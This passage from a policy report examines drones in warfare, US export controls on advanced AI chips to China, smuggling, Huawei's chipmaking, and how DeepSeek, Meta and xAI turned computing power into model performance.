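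Sceptics reply that drones may look stronger than they are because of the quality of the forces fighting. An article in War on the Rocks cites Jeremy Black's argument that medieval cavalry dominated because the infantry of the time was bad. Ukraine's recent improvement gives the sceptics some support, because RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes it partly to better use of drones but much more to combining them with infantry and artillery.

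The two camps disagree less about the importance of organisation than they seem to. Zagorodnyuk says that simple drones work because Ukraine uses them in large numbers, shares information and constantly makes changes, and Biddle would presumably agree. They disagree mainly about whether the old ways of fighting can survive with adjustments, and the answer could change if drones that choose their own targets become reliable.

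### Scharre on the American lead

For decades the United States relied on weapons that its enemies could not match, such as stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre says he thinks the country can't repeat this with drones or AI, because both spread too quickly. He expects the advantage to go to the armed forces that adopt them first and use them best. He cites Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the average gap between the two sides' technology was less than three years.

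Scharre's main example is the American war with Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026. American aircraft carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran launched about 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region. Defenders sometimes fired a $4 million Patriot missile at a drone worth about $35,000, less than a hundredth as much. Some interceptors cost only around $15,000, so the most lopsided exchanges happened because defenders had too few of the cheaper ones. The United States could have built more of them, which supports his view that its problem is mostly one of adoption.

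He supports the same point by comparing output. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army was buying 50,000, even though small drones need no special technology. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American effort.

Scharre goes too far when he says that the United States no longer has a discernible advantage in emerging technologies. American aircraft dominated the skies over Iran, and both armies in Ukraine have had to worry about losing an American satellite service. Scharre himself makes a large exception for advanced chips. He wants Washington to keep them from China because an army needs a lot of computing power to use AI widely, and he does not expect China to be able to make the best chips without foreign equipment.

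## Advanced chips and the American export controls on China

Many Chinese factories make drone motors and batteries, but every leading AI chip depends on a few companies outside China. Since October 2022 the United States has used that dependence to keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. China has money, engineers and a strong AI industry, so the controls are close to a direct test of how much access to technology matters.

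### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip passes through several stages, and one or a few companies dominate most of them. The shares below are estimates for 2025, mainly from the research firms TrendForce, Counterpoint and Epoch AI.

| Stage | Leader | Leader's share | Nearest Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | all of them | a laboratory prototype |
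| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 70% of revenue, about 90% of the most advanced chips | SMIC, about 5% of revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | over half, with Samsung and Micron making nearly all the rest | CXMT, just starting |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | about 60% of the world's AI compute | Huawei |

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer to mark out the circuits. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw very fine lines. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and each droplet gives off a flash of EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers it with extremely smooth mirrors. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to get from early research to machines ready for mass production, around 2019. Each costs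 roughly $200 million. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not given it an export licence.

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. A newcomer with the same machines would still struggle to match it, because a speck of dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a chip. A standard approximation for the share of chips that work is

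Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of serious defects per square centimetre. The defect rates below are invented, but the larger area is close to that of an H100.

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip of 1 cm² | AI chip of 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% work | 45% work |
| 0.3 | 74% work | 9% work |

If defects triple, a maker of phone chips loses less than a fifth of its output, while a maker of AI chips loses four fifths. Manufacturers can rescue some damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts, so real losses are smaller. TSMC reduces defects by tracing faults across millions of wafers. A new company needs customers to get that practice, but will struggle to win them without it.

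High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data to the processor fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. Its makers stack eight or twelve memory chips and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. If each layer had a 99 per cent chance of working, about 89 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would work, but if the chance were 95 per cent, only about 54 per cent would.

Nvidia designs its chips and has TSMC make them. Nvidia released its programming software, CUDA, in 2007, and engineers have written AI code for it ever since. They have to rewrite and test much of that code before a rival chip is equally useful. Google and Amazon have done this for their own chips, but TSMC makes those too.

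The last stage is much easier to enter, because anyone with land, electricity and permission to buy chips can build a data centre. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's chips could therefore rent them from many owners.

### When dependence on a supplier is strategic

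Governments call many goods strategic simply because they are useful or sophisticated. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter test, which they write as a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's value to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit that doesn't fall on the firms and military services dealing in the asset, so they tend to neglect it. Nationalization is the degree to which that cost or benefit is confined to one country rather than shared with its rivals. If any of the three is near zero, so is the asset's strategic value. Machine guns, for example, are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they need no special attention from the head of government.

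In their account, dependence on a supplier becomes strategic when a good is essential, has few substitutes, and comes from so few places that an adversary could plausibly interrupt the supply. Private buyers underestimate this danger because a firm that loses its supplier bears only its own losses, not those of the whole country. In 1988 an American clothing-fibre company called Avtex announced it was closing. It turned out to be the only source of a rayon fibre that the United States needed for missiles and rockets, and certifying a substitute would have taken longer than the remaining stocks would last. The government helped arrange a deal to keep the company open.

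Officials also make the opposite mistake of treating a whole industry as strategic. In 1986 the United States negotiated limits on imports of machine tools in general, although Japan dominated only some kinds and new suppliers were appearing in Europe. The limits held back those new suppliers as well. The same caution applies to chips, since China can make or buy plenty of ordinary ones.

A determined country can sometimes escape its dependence on foreign supplies. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. Britain's blockade cut off the supply, but German chemists had learned to make nitrogen compounds from air. Without them, Germany might have lost much sooner. French saltpetre collectors had overcome an earlier British monopoly in a similar way. But Germany had solved the chemistry before the war started,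 while China still had no EUV machine of its own in 2022.

Ding and Dafoe distinguish goods that a country must keep buying, such as oil, from weapons it can acquire once and keep. AI chips fall in between. Chips already in Chinese data centres keep working for years, so a ban on sales harms China gradually, as rivals install newer ones. Rented compute is more like oil, because the owner can cut it off in a day.

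Exploiting a rival's dependence also carries risks. Companies that make chipmaking tools rely on sales to pay for research, and American firms had about half of the world market when Ding and Dafoe wrote. If those firms lost Chinese sales to European and Japanese competitors, the competitors could use the revenue to catch up. The United States also depends on other countries, since its AI companies rely on a Dutch toolmaker and a Taiwanese factory.

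Ding and Dafoe thought debates about AI paid too much attention to dependence and too little to spreading the technology through the economy. They published before ChatGPT, when most AI systems needed far less compute than they do now. Growing demand for chips has since made their judgement less certain, but it doesn't show that spreading AI matters less.

### Four years of controls

The controls began on 7 October 2022. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, had said that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, it now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible", according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022). The new rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls,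 covered chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and the work of American citizens in Chinese chip factories. They also covered some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so the United States can forbid TSMC to make certain chips for Chinese customers.

| Date | American measure | What Chinese companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and the tools to make them | Buy fast chips with slower connections |
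| October 2023 | Stricter chip limits, more countries and tools | Buy weaker chips, or rent abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | Use stocks, or rent abroad |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing, never enforced | Rent abroad |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips such as the H200 | Buy licensed chips, or rent abroad |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent to Chinese companies | Buy licensed chips, or rent small amounts |

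The first rules restricted a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold China versions with slower connections, which were nearly as good for many purposes. In October 2023 BIS stopped testing connection speed and began measuring performance density, the processing power per square millimetre, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resale. BIS said the aim was to restrict both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them.

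Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but plenty of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it ran trained models well. The December 2024 rules restricted exports of HBM itself. They were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

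BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in the Biden administration's last days in office, required licences for chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and for the first time controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule's country quotas would cover a vast range of mainstream products, regardless of who used them or how small the data centre was. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it had no replacement ready.

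President Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an advanced chip though not its best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for such sales and introduced case-by-case review. The rule limits total shipments of a product to China to half of what the seller ships to American users, so the cap stops growing once Americans move on to newer chips. Buyers must also screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

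From December 2025 to May 2026, officials approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing data described in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. The number delivered may be much lower, because Beijing had been pressing its companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

### The rule of November 2026

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the top importers of advanced AI chips by 2025. Much of the demand came from Chinese companies, which American rules barred from buying these chips but apparently not from renting them.

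On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule against such renting and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual attribution as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule went on public display on 16 November and took effect on 19 November.

The rule on remote access to American AI chips abroad requires a licence when a data centre provides more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about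 760 H100s, close to the 750 H100 or H200 chips reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest AI data centres have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s, so the threshold allows small projects without a licence, but not a leading developer's main training runs.

A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work between sites, because the rule counts data centres that share resources as one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the count also includes chips that a company already owns abroad if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Using an intermediary doesn't avoid the limit either. The rule covers customers that train or supply models for Chinese companies, and if a data centre won't reveal who its customers are, a supplier must assume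 that the rule covers them, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run such systems in Malaysia but also build advanced AI models there. The same chips can do either job, so officials will have to find out what a data centre uses them for. Mint reports that applicants must show that a site does only commercial work that poses no threat to national security.

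The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if suppliers report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, and tighter checks on chips that unfamiliar designers order from factories such as TSMC's. These checks matter because TSMC had earlier made large numbers of processors that ended up in Huawei's AI chips, after a customer concealed where they were going.

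Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep renting without one "face future export restrictions", in wording that Morrison Foerster quotes. Mint also lists fines, criminal charges and blacklisting as possible penalties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

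Past rentals may also carry legal risk, because BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and that BIS had backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority over remote access. A company could cite both facts if it challenged the rule in court.

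### How much compute is at stake

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours strict controls, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips about 22 per cent. The remaining 54 per cent or so would be Chinese-made chips and legal imports. These shares are much less certain than they look, because smugglers hide their sales and Chinese companies publish little about the compute they rent.

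The table below sets China's present compute at 100 and shows the effects of different losses. The last column assumes that China's remaining compute keeps doubling every year, which is an invented rate.

| Loss | Compute left | Growth needed to replace it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of rented compute | 88 | 14% | about 2 months |
| All rented compute | 76 | 32% | about 5 months |
| All rented and smuggled compute | 54 | 85% | about 11 months |

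The last row exaggerates what enforcement could do in 2027, since smuggled chips already in China would keep running. But the delay would be longer if rented chips had been the fastest-growing part of the total. American companies may also rent the chips that Chinese customers give up, in which case they would gain the computing power those customers lost. Mint quotes a researcher in Singapore who thinks only American companies could match the lost demand.

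The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is so wide because the think tank inferred it from press reports, court cases and traders' claims. Epoch AI counted publicly known AI supercomputers in early 2025 and found that about 75 per cent of their total performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. But it thought its list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and it counted machines by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

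In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei's chip output that year would provide about 5 per cent as much processing power as Nvidia's, and that the figure would fall to about 2 per cent by 2027. His estimate depends on how many chips SMIC can make for Huawei, a number neither company publishes.

These studies all find that China has much less compute than the United States and that foreign chips supply a large part of China's compute, but none confirms the Institute for Progress's percentages.

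### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

Chinese technology companies have to explain their spending to shareholders, so their statements give some evidence of whether they lack chips. Martin Lau, the president of WeChat's owner Tencent, said in November 2023 that the company had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips for at least a couple more generations of its main AI model, and he was similarly confident in May 2025. In November 2025, however, Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than it had planned, because of the supply of AI chips. It had enough chips for its own products, which it was prioritising over renting compute to cloud customers.

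Alibaba reported harm much earlier. In November 2023 it cancelled plans to spin off its cloud business, citing the American controls. Two years later its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders.

Executives usually want investors to believe their company is doing well, so an admission that it lacks chips is more informative than a claim that it has plenty. Tencent's change of tone also fits the idea that a ban on sales takes effect gradually, as stocks run down. But Wu blamed a worldwide shortage of chips and memory, and American cloud companies were also complaining of shortages at the time. The statements show that a lack of chips limited both companies' growth by late 2025, but not how much of the shortage the controls caused.

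### Smuggling

The first argument against the controls is that determined buyers get round them. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to an indictment that appears to concern the same scheme, an American export officer asked in December 2025 to see a company's Nvidia servers in a South-East Asian warehouse, and the company showed the officer dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines. The indictment also alleges that servers worth $510 million or more went to China through this company, which had purchased them.

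Enforcement has been limited. The United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, one of whom covered all of South-East Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress pays for them. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but the company opposes a bill that would require location checks.

The November rule may even increase smuggling. Some people in the industry expect smaller companies with only Chinese customers to sell their chips into China if they can't rent them out. The new officers and the licences for the five countries are meant to prevent that, but they are still unproven. Smuggling is still a poor substitute for open trade. The buyer pays middlemen, has no guarantee of repairs, and can't easily order tens of thousands of identical chips for a single site.

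### Huawei, SMIC and cheap electricity

Critics also argue that China can make its own chips. In August 2023, Huawei surprised many American officials by releasing a phone with a fairly advanced processor made by SMIC. SMIC had no EUV machine, so it used older lithography machines and drew the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and allows more errors. AI chips are larger than phone chips, so by the yield formula, a much larger share of them should be defective. Huawei's output of AI chips has been modest compared with Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026.

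High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be as big an obstacle as chip manufacturing at SMIC. Huawei stockpiled foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls and later announced its own, but Chinese companies have little experience mass-producing it.

Cheap electricity makes up for part of the gap. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding capacity far faster. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 chips with a Nvidia system of 72. Huawei's had about 1.7 times the processing power but used about four times the electricity, so each calculation took well over twice as much energy. China has enough electricity to run such systems, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were halving power bills for data centres that used Chinese chips. But China still has to get the chips, and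 a system that needs five times as many makes the shortage worse.

### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

The most serious objection to the controls is that they could strengthen Huawei in the long run. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips may buy Huawei's instead, giving it revenue and practice. Ding and Dafoe's account of industries that learn by doing suggests how this could work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would profit from looser controls, has argued that Nvidia has lost nearly all of a market it once dominated because of them, and that the United States would do better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

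Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are making progress on the hardest step. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

It is harder to show that the controls caused this progress. China published Made in China 2025, its plan to lead in ten strategic industries, seven years before the October 2022 rules. Beijing also kept urging companies to buy Chinese chips after Washington had agreed to allow sales of the H200 to them, which suggests that it wants independence whatever the United States does. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, but they also denied Huawei and SMIC the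 best tools. China's chipmakers would be further along if they could use EUV machines and TSMC's factories.

The long-run effect of the controls depends on when China can make competitive chips in large numbers. If that takes until the mid-2030s, the controls will have kept China short of compute for over a decade. If it takes until 2029, the shortage will have ended much sooner, and American companies will have lost a large market and will face a stronger competitor. China can also retaliate in the meantime. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, and the United States suspended some of its own new controls as part of the truce that followed.

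### What to look for in 2027

The first evidence should come from Malaysia after 17 February. If American customers take over chips that ByteDance and Alibaba used to rent, and both companies tell investors they are short of compute, the controls are probably working. A rising black-market price for Nvidia chips in China would also suggest this, because it would mean that smugglers could not meet the extra demand. If the price held steady while China's cloud business kept growing, that would suggest buyers had found other ways to get chips.

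Huawei's output is the best measure of the longer argument. Independent examination of its new chips could show whether SMIC made the processors and a Chinese company made the memory. If Huawei produced a million or more such chips in 2027 and could sell them without heavy subsidies, the critics' case would be much stronger. A working chip from the Shenzhen machine would also strengthen it greatly, though going from a laboratory sample to mass production would still take years. McGuire's forecast will look better if Huawei is still using up old stocks of foreign parts.

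Washington could also make the test less useful by licensing most existing rentals or letting another 900,000 chips go to China. Strong Chinese results would then be little evidence of whether a country can do without American chips.

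## AI developers with much and little computing power

Chips alone do not decide who leads in AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, came close to the leading American models in 2024 with chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export controls. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI had far more chips but still spent long periods behind their rivals.

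### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model in less than two months on 2,048 H800 chips, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. On DeepSeek's tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of that year.

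Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with the training of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta had released a few months earlier. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on unrestricted H100s, about eleven times as many, and its model was no better.

Most of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, which is a word or part of a word. V3's 671 billion parameters are divided among many small networks, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the computation for training at 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so this tenfold difference explains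 nearly all of the gap in chip-hours.

DeepSeek also stored many of its numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which halves the memory they need. And it compressed the data that a model keeps about earlier text while it writes. V3 keeps about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama, so a 100,000-token document takes up about 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama.

DeepSeek's most telling method made up for the H800's connections to other chips, which are slower than the H100's. These connections matter because the experts in a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips, which have to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that each chip calculated on one batch of data while it sent and received another. This avoided most of the delay that the slower connections would have caused.

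DeepSeek's figure for the chip-hours it used to train V3 is believable, although some people thought it was too low. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million hours, using standard formulas for how much compute a model of a given size needs. V3 therefore fits the same formulas as other models.

### What the $5.6 million left out

V3's training cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. That figure became famous in January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. According to DeepSeek's report, the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

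SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to run. TechSpot reported that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

Comparing $1.6 billion with $5.6 million is unfair to DeepSeek, because $1.6 billion is the price of all its computing hardware and $5.6 million is the rent for part of it for two months. At the same rent of $2 an hour per chip, Meta's final training run would have cost about $62 million. DeepSeek did save money, but it found the methods for doing so through years of experiments on a stock of chips that few universities or start-ups could afford. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments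 of advanced chips are the problem".

### Meta and xAI

In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, about fifty times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. The first models came out in April 2025 and disappointed most developers who tried them, and Meta postponed the largest one.

Meta then reorganised its AI teams. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple, reportedly offering some of them packages worth over $100 million. In October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams. The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

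The firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one Intelligence Index. These are approximate scores from the version it used in spring 2026.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Google, OpenAI | early 2026 | 57 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 52 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | early 2026 | 48 |
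| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 18 |

Meta already had the chips when it trained Llama 4, so its recovery is some of the best evidence that organisation matters among AI developers. But the jump from 18 to 52 exaggerates the effect of organisation, because Llama 4 Maverick did not work through problems step by step before answering. That method raises scores a great deal, and every leading developer had adopted it by 2026. Meta also kept buying chips throughout the recovery.

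xAI, founded in 2023, assembled 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days in 2024 and then doubled the number. Its Grok 4 briefly topped the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, before OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it the next month. Epoch AI ranked xAI's second site, Colossus 2, as the largest operating AI data centre in the world in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. A huge amount of compute helped a newcomer reach the front in about two years but didn't keep it there.

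The number of chips a company has is a poor guide to how much computing power goes into its best model. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, and any developer may use more computing power to serve customers than to do research. If outsiders could see how each company divides its computing power, some of the mismatch between chips and results would probably disappear.

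### How far behind the Chinese models are

By 2026 nearly all the strongest open-weight models came from China, so estimates of the open-weight gap and of the Chinese gap mostly concern the same models.

| Estimate | Date | Gap behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on its own V4-Pro, reasoning tests | 2026 | about 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, a US government testing centre, on V4-Pro | May 2026 | about 8 months |
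| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | January 2026 | 7 months on average |
| Stanford's AI Index, using the Arena leaderboard | 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis, best open-weight model | September 2026 | 46 points against 58 |

DeepSeek's estimate comes from its own report on the model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Arena figure comes from Elbaum's *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026). In the last row, the open-weight model is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose score Xiaomi reported itself, and the American model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

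On Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The ratings, like those in chess, have an arbitrary zero point, so only differences in points are meaningful. The fall in the gap from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent therefore doesn't show that it has almost closed. If the top model has a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7 per cent gap is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the higher-rated model in roughly 56 of every 100 comparisons. Many voters also ask everyday questions that both models answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how well the models would do a long programming task.

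Developers can also tune a model for a particular test. In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had adjusted for conversation ranked second on Arena. The version Meta released ranked about 32nd.

CAISI used some unpublished tests, which are harder to tune a model for, and this may be why it found a larger gap than DeepSeek did. It also tested abilities other than reasoning. Both have an interest in the answer, but their estimates are only a few months apart. Differences in points are harder to interpret because they depend on how difficult the tests are. Gaps in months are also measured from public release, and a company may finish a model long before releasing it.

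### Distillation

It would be less impressive that Chinese developers trail by half a year if they had trained their models on American models' answers. This technique, called distillation, requires only rented access to the American models, so export controls on chips don't prevent it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that Chinese start-ups do this, according to The Decoder.

Elbaum thinks distillation very probably accounts for a significant part of China's progress. He argues that Chinese developers have too little compute to discover the same abilities by trial and error, and that other factors can't make up for the shortage. This is an argument by elimination, and he accepts that the effect would be hard to measure.

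One of his examples also makes distillation look cheaper than it is. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent $600 to produce a model that followed instructions well, which he contrasts with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama. But the researchers started from Llama's weights, so the $600 came on top of what Meta had spent and covered only teaching the model to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model.

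Anthropic has made the most detailed accusation, saying in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. At several thousand tokens each, those would total around a billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4 on more than 32 trillion. But a small number of excellent examples can matter a lot in the last stage of training, so the effect may still have been large, especially for MiniMax and Moonshot, which Anthropic accused of far more exchanges.

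DeepSeek trained V3 cheaply because of the model's design and the way the chips divided the work, not because of distillation. Distillation better explains why the gap in test scores stays so small. If American companies made large-scale copying much harder and the gap then grew, the case for this explanation would be much stronger.

### The Blackwell fingerprints

DeepSeek and others may also have had better chips than they were supposed to have. The United States does not allow the export to China of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, without a licence. Early in 2026 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese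 AI Models*. Neither the official nor Kratsios gave technical evidence.

On 12 November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published work on using a model's weights to identify the type of chip on which they were first generated. Before training begins, a program fills the weights with random numbers generated from a single number, the seed. Their arrangement depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132, B200 and B300 Blackwells have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 versions have 152. Training leaves a few of the original values almost unchanged, so researchers can search for the seed and core count that would have produced them.

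DePue searched about six trillion combinations and found that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. For the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he also ran the program on a real B300, a Blackwell chip, which reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights, 445 of them exactly. An H100, an older Nvidia chip, could not reproduce them. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, as Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*.

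This is strong evidence about which chips created the starting weights, but weaker evidence about which chips did the training, because a developer could create the weights on one machine and train the model on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as saying their finding "supports, without proving" that Blackwells did the training. The weights also can't show where the chips were, and Mahadik, in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, mentions rented data centres abroad as one possibility. DePue says unnamed researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results. However, by mid-November no outside group had repeated all the tests on real chips.

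DePue's group estimated that five of the training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The group has little confidence in these numbers, which depend on guesses about how long training took. At about $70,000 a chip, the price used in Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, 12,000 chips would cost around $840 million.

If the claims are right, DeepSeek-V4 is a poor example of a developer managing without advanced chips. The claims don't affect V3, which DeepSeek trained on Hoppers. 12,000 Blackwells provide roughly as much processing power as 27,000 H100s, so the five runs together would have used well under a third of Meta's cluster for Llama 4. The newest models from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others that DePue examined still matched Hopper, although the fingerprint can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, which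 the controls also cover.

DeepSeek's V5 model may provide a cleaner test in 2027. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, DeepSeek plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. If it does, and V5 is strong, that would show that good engineers can work around much weaker hardware.

### Can research skill replace compute?

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company trying to keep its costs down raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers add less and less unless they also get more compute. A common formula for research output is

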